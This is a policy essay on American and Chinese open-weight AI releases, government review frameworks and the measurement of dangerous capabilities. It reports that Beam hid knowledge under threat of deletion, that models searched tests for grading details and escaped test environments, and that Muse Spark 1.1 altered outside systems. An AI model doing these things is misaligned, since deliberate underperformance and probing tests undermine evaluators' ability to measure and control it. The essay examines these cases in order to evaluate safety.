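These releases may have added more for attackers with less equipment. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers, and Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with about the same performance as Inkling at a quarter of its size. The full-precision version of Inkling needs at least eight of Nvidia's best processors. If developers keep shrinking models this way, comparing the abilities of two models will miss much of what a new release adds.

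Other American open models are much smaller than the Chinese leaders. Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, has at most 27 billion parameters, and the research institute Ai2 published Olmo 3 that November with at most 32 billion. Kimi K2 is about thirty times as large. Neither American developer was trying to publish the most capable open model in the world. A small model can still be dangerous, and Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

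### Other reasons to publish

Competition with China clearly motivates some of these releases. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Reflection chose a Chinese model as its benchmark, and *A powerful new model from startup Reflection* (Olson, 2026) describes the company as a challenger to both China and the American AI giants. But every company in the table had other reasons to publish, and it could act on most of them without releasing a more dangerous model.

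Nvidia is the clearest case because it sells the chips that open models run on. It has its own family of open models, Nemotron, and has invested in Reflection. A popular Chinese model can also increase demand for computing power, so Nvidia would have a reason to support open weights even if American models already led.

Thinking Machines earns money from Tinker, a service on which customers adapt models to their own work. The company's *Inkling* (2026) says its model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommends it as a base for customisation. A free model brings customers to the paid service, and for that it has to be easy to adapt and reasonably good. This puts less pressure on a release threshold than competing for first place would.

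Meta can use free models to weaken its rivals. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI or Anthropic when customers stop paying for access to models. This incentive explained Llama better than it explains Muse Spark, because Meta now sells access to its models too. The licence for Muse Spark Open has limited commercial terms, which suggests that Meta still hopes to earn money from the model.

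Reflection markets its models on the independence they give customers. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, argues that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). The company also emphasises that Beam is cheap to run. It has agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, which would want an American model that they control even if it were somewhat weaker than a Chinese one.

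The American companies also compete with each other. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable "US open-weight model", and Reflection says Beam is three to four times more efficient than other Western open models. A company that cannot beat the Chinese models may still want to offer the best American or Western alternative. This rivalry would continue if Chinese developers stopped publishing models, but the winning models might be less capable.

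Chinese releases also make American models cheaper to build. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final phase of training. A Chinese company can therefore make American open models more capable even if no one in the United States is trying to match it. This is technical progress rather than a race, although it leads to the same increase in capability.

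Usage figures suggest that companies gain less from having the strongest model than the racing argument assumes. OpenRouter, which sends users' requests to many different models, tracks which ones they choose. In early October, according to Forlini, the most popular American open model there was a Nemotron model, in sixth place, and the next was gpt-oss, in nineteenth, fourteen months after its release. Inkling must have ranked lower than both, even though it beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on all seven reasoning and coding tests in Inkling's own model card. OpenRouter does not count people who run models on their own computers, and its users may care more about price than others do. Still, the ranking gives American companies a good reason to compete on cost.

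### Which thresholds have risen

American open models have moved closer to the levels that developers consider dangerous. In 2025 gpt-oss was just below High in biology but far below it in cybersecurity. If Beam is about as capable as GLM-5.2, it also roughly matches the closed models of February 2026 in cybersecurity. Reflection's comparison was general, though, and may not extend to hacking. Inkling 2 Small is even stronger at programming. On a test of speeding up code for graphics chips, it solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks, against 63 for Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity.

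Technical progress alone could have narrowed these margins. Meta's return is the release that competition is most likely to have brought forward, because the company had decided to keep its flagship closed and then changed its mind soon after Kimi K3 appeared. But Meta was also promoting a philosophy of wide access and now had a stronger model to sell, so the timing is only moderate evidence that Chinese competition was the cause.

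Written thresholds have changed less clearly. OpenAI added its clause about rivals before it released gpt-oss and did not need it for that release. Meta has renamed its safety framework twice since early 2025. It describes the April 2026 version, which added tests for loss of control, as more rigorous. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* classifies a model as high risk if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophic threat scenario. The 2025 framework used a similar standard, significant uplift towards such a scenario, so there is no obvious loosening between those two versions. Meta released Muse Spark Open under a third version, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and did not explain in the announcement how its release thresholds compare with the earlier ones.

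Developers have not become uniformly more lenient in applying their limits. Worst-case fine-tuning is a harsher test than counting refusals, and both OpenAI and Thinking Machines published their results. Thinking Machines also planned to offer Inkling 2 Small on its own servers for about a week, while outsiders finished testing it, before publishing the weights. A week is short, but it leaves time to cancel the release if the testers find something serious. Developers did become more lenient when they made added risk the main question, because that test has no upper limit.

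OpenAI had its own release limit, and gpt-oss was below it. Meta also had one and states that Muse Spark Open complied with it. Thinking Machines has promised to publish conditions for stopping but had not set any when it released Inkling, so outsiders had no fixed limit to judge that decision by.

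## How the US government has treated open-weight models

No federal rule requires American companies to keep a model's weights private above a set level of danger. Thinking Machines could therefore publish Inkling without having to meet a fixed limit of its own or the government's. In 2024 officials planned to monitor open models for signs of danger, but by 2025 they were promoting them. In August 2026 the White House reportedly left open models out of a new review that covers closed ones.

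### From monitoring to promotion

In its 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and build up the staff and expertise to respond if one proved dangerous. The agency found too little evidence at that point to justify restricting publication through measures such as export controls, licences or staged releases. It also considered a third policy, which was to accept openness and perhaps subsidise it.

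In 2024, competition with China gave the US government reasons both for and against restricting open-weight models. The NTIA thought restrictions might stop rival countries from building on American models, as many Chinese companies were then doing with Llama. But it also thought restrictions might drive investment and talent abroad and strengthen those rivals. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, keeping American weights private could no longer deny China a strong open model.

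In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight models (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish their models, and the government promises to support those who do. Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) describes the plan's overall aim as American "global dominance" in AI.

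The plan included a section on testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, which Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The plan also gave CAISI, the government's testing centre, the task of studying Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. But it set no level of danger at which the government would stop encouraging a company to publish a model.

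Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, saw the administration's approach to export controls as a response to Chinese open models. In an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2025), he argued that if Chinese firms keep publishing models close to the best American ones, advanced capabilities "will proliferate no matter what the US does". This applies the marginal-risk argument to a whole country. It gives the government a reason not to restrict an American model that matches a Chinese one, but it doesn't justify letting an American company be the first to release a model with a dangerous capability.

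### The June order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

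Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order rules this out by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The order bases the "covered" label on a model's cyber ability, which doesn't depend on whether people can download the model.

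Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, though Americans lost access as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had apparently acted on a jailbreak report from Amazon, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

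Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits on American models could let Chinese rivals win in foreign markets.

The government could do this only because the companies ran the models on their own servers. An official worried about a dangerous open model would have to act before its release, so the exemption that followed in August matters more for open models than it would for closed ones.

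### What the August framework exempts

On August 4 White House staff presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but did not publish it. The public knows about its treatment of open models only from journalists' anonymous sources.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also specifies that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy for its account of the exemption. The two accounts agree but may not be fully independent, since only a handful of companies were in the room, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook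 private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

An American company that plans to publish weights therefore does not have to consider whether to offer the model for review first. Companies releasing closed models now face a review that open-weight developers do not. The exemption does not change any company's own release threshold, and nobody in the government has declared open models safe. It also did not remove an existing requirement, because no earlier federal rule had required companies to submit open models for approval.

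That review puts more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues. The June withdrawal supports this argument, because a company that refuses to cooperate knows what the Commerce Department can do. An open-weight developer might face similar pressure over its other products, but the framework gives officials no routine occasion to apply it.

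The limits of the exemption are also unclear. Nolan's source says the framework does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. It is also not clear what happens when a company sells a model as a closed product and publishes the weights months later. Reviewers might test the model before the first launch, but any findings that relied on classifiers and account checks would be out of date once the weights were published, because nobody can enforce those safeguards on a downloaded copy.

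### Whether officials will include open models later

Officials described the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies that they were considering whether to add open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays a similar account from the Wall Street Journal, that an exempt model might face review if its abilities jumped.

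Eight days after the meeting, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) called this a reversal, or at least a softening, of the earlier position. No public report through early December shows that the White House has made the change.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, but the lawsuit has revealed little. The government released 132 pages in September, and Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out, as reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement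 with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials could have added open models to the framework without telling the public.

Even the reported change would leave a large gap, because "frontier-level" is defined relative to the most capable models. As closed models improve, the rule would let increasingly dangerous open models escape review, as would the levels of scrutiny that Tse and colleagues propose. The June order could avoid this if the classified test used a fixed level of cyber ability, but any such level and any plan for updating it are secret.

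### Whether the review should cover open models

Amodei wants mandatory testing for both open and closed models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) makes a longer argument for including open models. He thinks any good reason for supervising the safety of closed models also applies to open ones.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, it reached the internet because an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and did so in October. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from testing just because Meta plans to release its weights. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's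 systems.

Critics of this idea reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. An attacker could take a model that the government approved for refusing dangerous requests and alter it to answer them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it gave him instructions, though his test didn't show that they would have worked.

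MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and close the customer's account. It can't do either when someone runs a downloaded model.

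Government testers could remove a model's refusals themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure what the model can do without them, so a review would not have to rely on safeguards. The results would be evidence on whether the company should publish the weights at all. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly recommends that reviewers combine tests for dangerous capabilities with an analysis of how the developer will release the model.

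Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy accepts that a review needs the power to ban models that fail, but critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Illegal copies would survive, but ordinary companies would avoid them. He would rely on cooperation with China for the rest, and give Washington leverage by making access to the American market depend on passing the tests.

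Most of this difficulty disappears for an unreleased American model. Only the developer has the weights, so an order not to publish them would work, whereas a Chinese model may already be on thousands of computers when American testers first see it. The case for reviewing American open models is therefore much stronger than for reviewing Chinese ones, but reviewing only American models would burden the very companies that Washington wants to help. A wait of up to 30 days would probably do them little harm, but a refusal could lose them the market if a Chinese company had already published something equivalent.

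Some open-weight developers might even prefer to be included in government reviews. Nolan reports that some worry customers will choose closed models because those are "government-approved". A bank comparing an open model with a closed one could reasonably count a completed government review in the closed model's favour.

### Why the White House exempted open models

The simplest explanation for excluding open models is that they were less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, and the reported plan to include them once they reach the frontier fits this explanation. But the framework already covered only state-of-the-art models, so it would have left out weaker open models anyway. Officials did not need to exclude open models as a category or add a clause about not restricting them after release.

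Lobbying explains those features better. The industry letter supporting open weights appeared on July 24. The following week Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mitchell. The timing is suggestive, but Mitchell does not report what Huang asked for. MacCarthy partly credits the exemption to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. MacCarthy describes the campaign as a response to threatened restrictions on Chinese models, and thinks it "overshot its mark" when officials also exempted open models from safety review.

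Officials also wanted stronger American open models, largely because of China. In July the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models* connects his remark to fears that the American open-source industry was losing ground to China. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption may have the same purpose.

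Other evidence makes the government's commitment look weaker. A White House technology strategy published in August names 15 critical areas but never mentions open weights, though it describes its lists as incomplete (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, officials might have exempted open models even if no Chinese company had published one.

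These motives are hard to separate, partly because the companies that lobbied for open weights warned that the US could lose innovation to other countries. Future decisions could provide better evidence. If an American open model reaches the frontier and officials still do not review it, low capability cannot be the reason. If they do review it while Chinese companies continue to publish freely, competition was not decisive. Neither situation had arisen by December, because no American open model had matched the best closed ones. For now, the most plausible reading is that lobbying and the wish for American open models led officials to exempt the whole category, and that the capability gap made this seem safe.

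Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. The framework was unlikely to restrain them anyway, because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government.

### Proposed curbs on Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. In 2025 it discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they could guarantee its security and accepted liability for any breach. Few hosts could honestly give such a guarantee, so the order might have worked much like a ban on commercial hosting. People could still have downloaded the models and run them privately.

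The Commerce Department has also considered restrictions based on supply-chain security and use of the Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organisations. A listing may not stop Americans from using a company's models, although Axios reports that it would effectively cut off access without a licence. The department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face was still able to run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers in July 2026. The list mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, not what they may download from it for free.

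The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered a milder measure, an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. Officials have also complained more loudly about distillation and could punish the companies they accuse of it. On August 5, Axios described the government's approach to Chinese open models as "far from resolved".

If such curbs kept American businesses from using Kimi or GLM, an American developer could win those customers with a less capable model, so it would be under less pressure to release a more dangerous one. But customers in other countries could still choose the Chinese models. The curbs also would not change the marginal-risk calculation much, because a criminal who can download a Chinese model today could probably still get a copy.

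### State laws

Three states have laws that apply to large AI developers whether or not they publish their weights. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours. California requires similar frameworks but allows 15 days for most incident reports. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

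Meta is well above the revenue limit, but a startup such as Reflection AI or Thinking Machines may be below it and avoid the heavier duties. The laws mainly require disclosure, so a company could comply and still publish a dangerous model, though it would be harder for the company to quietly loosen a written threshold.

SB 53 also limits how far a company can use rivals' models as an excuse. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, the law lets it disregard information its model provides if people can already find that information in a source other than an AI foundation model, such as a textbook. The developer can't disregard information just because a Chinese model also provides it.

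Congress may override some of these rules. In June a bipartisan group circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

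## Whether the dangerous level can be measured

A fixed limit works only if a developer can tell which side of it a model is on. Companies define their limits by the harm a model could enable, such as by giving a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Developers can't test this by having novices make weapons, so they test models on safer tasks and infer the danger from the scores.

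### How a threshold becomes a test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, all of which had to turn a written threshold into something they could test. To do this, a developer describes an attacker and a goal, chooses tasks that stand in for the attack, and finds out how well people do on them. It then decides how far below the limit a score must be.

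Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an example from biology. The assumed attacker has no scientific training and wants to rebuild a known pandemic virus. Reflection tested Beam with four sets of written questions, two DNA design tasks on a computer and a test of refusals. It compared the results with those of 12 other open models and, for the written questions, with reference scores for human experts.

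| Written test | Human experts (%) | Beam (%) | Best of the 13 open models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 21.1 | 52 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31 | 61 | 61 (Beam) |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

Beam outscored the experts on all four tests, and all 13 models outscored them on human pathogens. If the expert score marked the dangerous level, all 13 would already be past it. Reflection does not draw that conclusion, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing the work. That is reasonable, but it means the expert score no longer helps to find the dangerous level.

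Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert scored the plans against 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

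Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The results support this for a typical novice, but thousands of people may download an open model, and the rare novice who does well matters more than the typical one. Everyone in the trial used AI, so it is unclear whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine. OpenAI's High threshold depends on that kind of comparison, with the tools of 2021 as the baseline. Refusals may also explain part of the difference between the groups. In the refusal test, Beam refused 65 percent of high-risk requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 36 percent. An attacker could remove the refusals from either model.

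The trial's design suits Reflection's own relative rule, which rates a model "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threat compared with other open models. Reflection gave Beam this rating in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control. Beam scored highest on human pathogens, but four other models were within a point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says the drawback of such comparisons is "risk creep". It also says that baselines from a set date could hold careful developers back while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

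### How far off a score can be

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, with a stated error of 0.9 points. Later that month, CAISI and AISI jointly reported 24 percent for the same model on the same test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), a difference of almost three times the stated error. Both numbers could be right, because small changes in setup can affect a score. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse on mathematics tests without a special prompt from Z.ai.

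Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. If the answers to a public test appear in the training data, the model may have memorized them. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on a public programming test but 19 points behind on a private one that CAISI wrote.

Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. In one test, Reflection warned Beam that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. Beam sometimes gave wrong answers to hide its knowledge, although another model monitoring its output detected this with high accuracy. During the DNA tasks, Beam and Inkling searched the test environment for information about grading. They found nothing useful, but a model that looks for signs of a test may behave differently when it finds them.

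Even extensive testing can leave the answer unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The company warned that ruling out the next capability level "may soon be difficult or impossible", as Zhang recounts. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators that month that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A low score means only that one group of testers, with the setup and time they had, did not get the model to do something dangerous.

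### How a released model becomes more dangerous

A test measures what a model can do with the training, tools and computing power it has at the time, but people who download the weights can later improve all three.

According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for a specific task. People who have the weights can use some of these techniques too. Thinking Machines notes that the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. An attacker could also train a model to find flaws, and a test run before that training would understate the danger.

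Better tools can also help a model do more. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models looked for a common flaw that lets users see other people's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent by itself, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 percent. Semgrep's system did not use GLM-5.2, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But an attacker could build a similar system around GLM-5.2 after its release.

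More computing power lets a model reason for longer or try again. On one of Reflection's DNA tasks, Beam averaged 27.9 percent per attempt, but the best of three attempts averaged 51.6 percent. An attacker in biology may not be able to tell which attempt is best, whereas a hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Defenders of a real network might notice the failures first, but cost would rarely stop an attacker from trying again. AISI estimated that one long run with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $1.19, although that model did not get as far as GLM-5.2.

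Comparisons between models may be more stable than their absolute scores. When AISI allowed 20 times as much text per task and used a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. This makes a rule based on comparison with other models easier to apply than one based on a fixed threshold, though it may permit more dangerous releases.

### How large the safety margin has to be

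An invented example shows how these uncertainties add up. The limit is again 60 on a 100-point danger scale, and the developer's test can be wrong by 3 points in either direction. After release, other people's fine-tuning and tools could raise the score by as much as 8 points. A model that scores 55 on the test, below the limit, could have a true score of 58 and reach 66 after release.

If *T* is the test result, *e* the largest test error, *g* the largest later gain and *D* the limit, the developer can be sure of staying within the limit only if

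*T* + *e* + *g* ≤ *D*.

Here *T* can be at most 60 − 3 − 8 = 49, so the developer needs a margin of 11 points.

The margin also makes it harder to lead in open models while staying below the dangerous level. To be sure of beating a Chinese model whose true score is *C*, the American developer needs *T* − *e* to be greater than *C*. It can meet both conditions only if *C* is less than *D* − 2*e* − *g*.

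| Test error | Later gain | Highest safe test result | A sure lead is possible if the Chinese model is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 57 | 54 |
| 3 | 8 | 49 | 46 |
| 3 | 15 | 42 | 39 |

A company that wants to lead could therefore release a higher-scoring model by assuming a smaller later gain. If it assumes 2 points instead of 8, it can release a model that scores 55 instead of 49. The written limit stays at 60, and outsiders will see the change only if the company publishes its estimate.

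Worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, replaces part of this guess with a measurement. Suppose a model scores 45 as released and 50 after the developer trains it for misuse. If the developer expects attackers to add at most another 3 points, the worst case is 50 + 3 + 3 = 56, which is below the limit.

It is still hard to estimate how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make a model. Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but other models might gain more. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate, before training a model, how much more dangerous it will be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with the model's size. A safety margin that suited gpt-oss may therefore be too small for a model several times larger.

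### What independent testers found

Independent testers have studied GLM-5.2 more closely than most open models. AISI and CAISI concentrated on cybersecurity.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 70 short hacking tasks, five attempts each | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Whole attacks |
| AISI: a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines | Reached step 11 on average | Active defenders |
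| CAISI: attacks on 41 known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 percent, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview | Finding the flaws |
| CAISI: 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 percent, against 70.5 for GPT-5.5 and 65.6 for Mythos Preview | Attacks on real organisations |

None of these tests corresponds exactly to a developer's threshold. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and the patch that fixes it, so a high score would not show that the model could find flaws by itself. AISI's network has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so success there would not show that a model could attack the hardened targets in OpenAI's definition of High.

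Failure is somewhat more informative than success, since a model that stops a third of the way through an undefended network probably cannot break into a defended one alone. But AISI could not tell whether models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going, and better tools might fix the second problem. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* comes closer to OpenAI's definition by including open-ended research on real targets, but GLM-5.2 did best on the more limited technical tasks.

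Comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models gives a rough measure of how dangerous it was. It matched the closed models of February 2026 on short tasks, so it was probably near OpenAI's High level on some skills, though it was weaker on long attacks. It could not be compared with Z.ai's own limit because, according to The Next Web, the company published no safety framework for it. None of the 12 companies in METR's comparison of safety frameworks is Chinese.

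SaferAI also tested biology, and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. The model refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks or sensitive biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks. The wording of the requests probably explains the difference, because an attacker can present the same work as ordinary security research.

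CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. This matters little for the exploit scores, because the model did not refuse those tasks. It matters more in biology, where CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. Most leading companies keep their biology tests private, according to *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the refusal test that Reflection used, so outsiders cannot easily check how close an open model is to a company's limit in biology.

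### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising way to publish a more capable model under the same limit.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents about dangerous topics from the data before training. Thinking Machines cites this as early evidence that filtering can reduce harmful abilities without affecting unrelated ones. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences, because filtered models resist malicious fine-tuning better than models given safeguards only after training.

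Filtering has limits beyond the risk that users supply the missing material. Researchers do not yet know which documents produce which abilities, so a filter may miss important material or remove useful science. *BioTIER* could help because it separates catastrophic knowledge from legitimate but risky research and harmless questions, which most tests do not. Developers also have to filter before the most expensive part of training, so they cannot easily correct a mistake in a finished model.

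Reflection left out collections of exploits and malware code when it trained Beam. It also filtered out sexual content and personal data, and plans filters for individual harms in future models. Beam's top score on human pathogens suggests that a biology filter might have made a considerable difference.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity, because the laboratory results a biological attacker needs may appear in only a few papers. Hacking mostly requires general skills that a model learns from ordinary programming, such as reading code and noticing where it does something unintended. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would ruin the model for its main customers.

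A developer can still avoid training a model specifically to hack, which should make it less dangerous. But anyone with the weights can add that training later for much less than it cost to build the model. In biology, an attacker would first have to find the missing material.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Another approach is to train a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Ideally, removing them would take almost as much work as training the model again. The results so far are much weaker than those for filtering. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can get the model to write the harmful examples needed to undo its own safety training.

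Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. These methods often hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best ones. Thinking Machines points to research that may explain why refusals are so fragile. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model may go on to help an attacker who gets it past those words.

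Developers can easily overestimate a new defence if they test it only against the attack they designed it to resist. An attacker can also edit the weights, merge the model with another one or compress it. In the example above, a developer should wait until independent researchers have tried to break a new safeguard before using it to justify a smaller allowance for later gains. A good biology filter could justify a smaller allowance, and it would also lower the model's initial danger score.

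### Who should do the measuring

Developers can test a model before anyone else, but they gain from results that make it look useful and harmless. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards. Reflection published much more, but it chose the comparison models and rated Beam under its own framework.

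Outside testers reduce this problem if they can choose their own tests and publish the results. But Thinking Machines itself summarised the findings of Inkling's outside testers. Testers that depend on a company for access may also hesitate to publish a result that would stop a release.

Government testers depend less on the companies, but they often publish their results late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after people could download the weights. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, although Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Governments have interests too. The US government, for example, wants American open models to succeed. Joint testing with another country makes it harder for either government to favour its own companies.

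Several proposals would make these judgements more consistent. Tse and colleagues want developers of frontier open models to simulate attacks on the weights and give auditors full access to them. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, methods or tools. The results would place a model in one of three zones:

- Green models can have a full open release, provided that even maliciously altered versions pose an acceptable risk.
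- Yellow models need a staged or restricted release.
- Red models stay unpublished until the developer has reassessed them.

The boundaries between the zones depend on a combined judgement about the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, the likely attackers and society's ability to cope with harm. Stronger social defences could therefore justify publishing a more dangerous model. This is sensible in principle, but a developer under competitive pressure could use an optimistic view of those defences to move a model from yellow to green.

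Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial before collecting data. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop developers from dismissing an alarming result by deciding afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic.

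Official guidance is less specific. In a second draft, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, calls for testing each field of risk separately and considering marginal risk, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, proposes combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks, many of which researchers are still developing.

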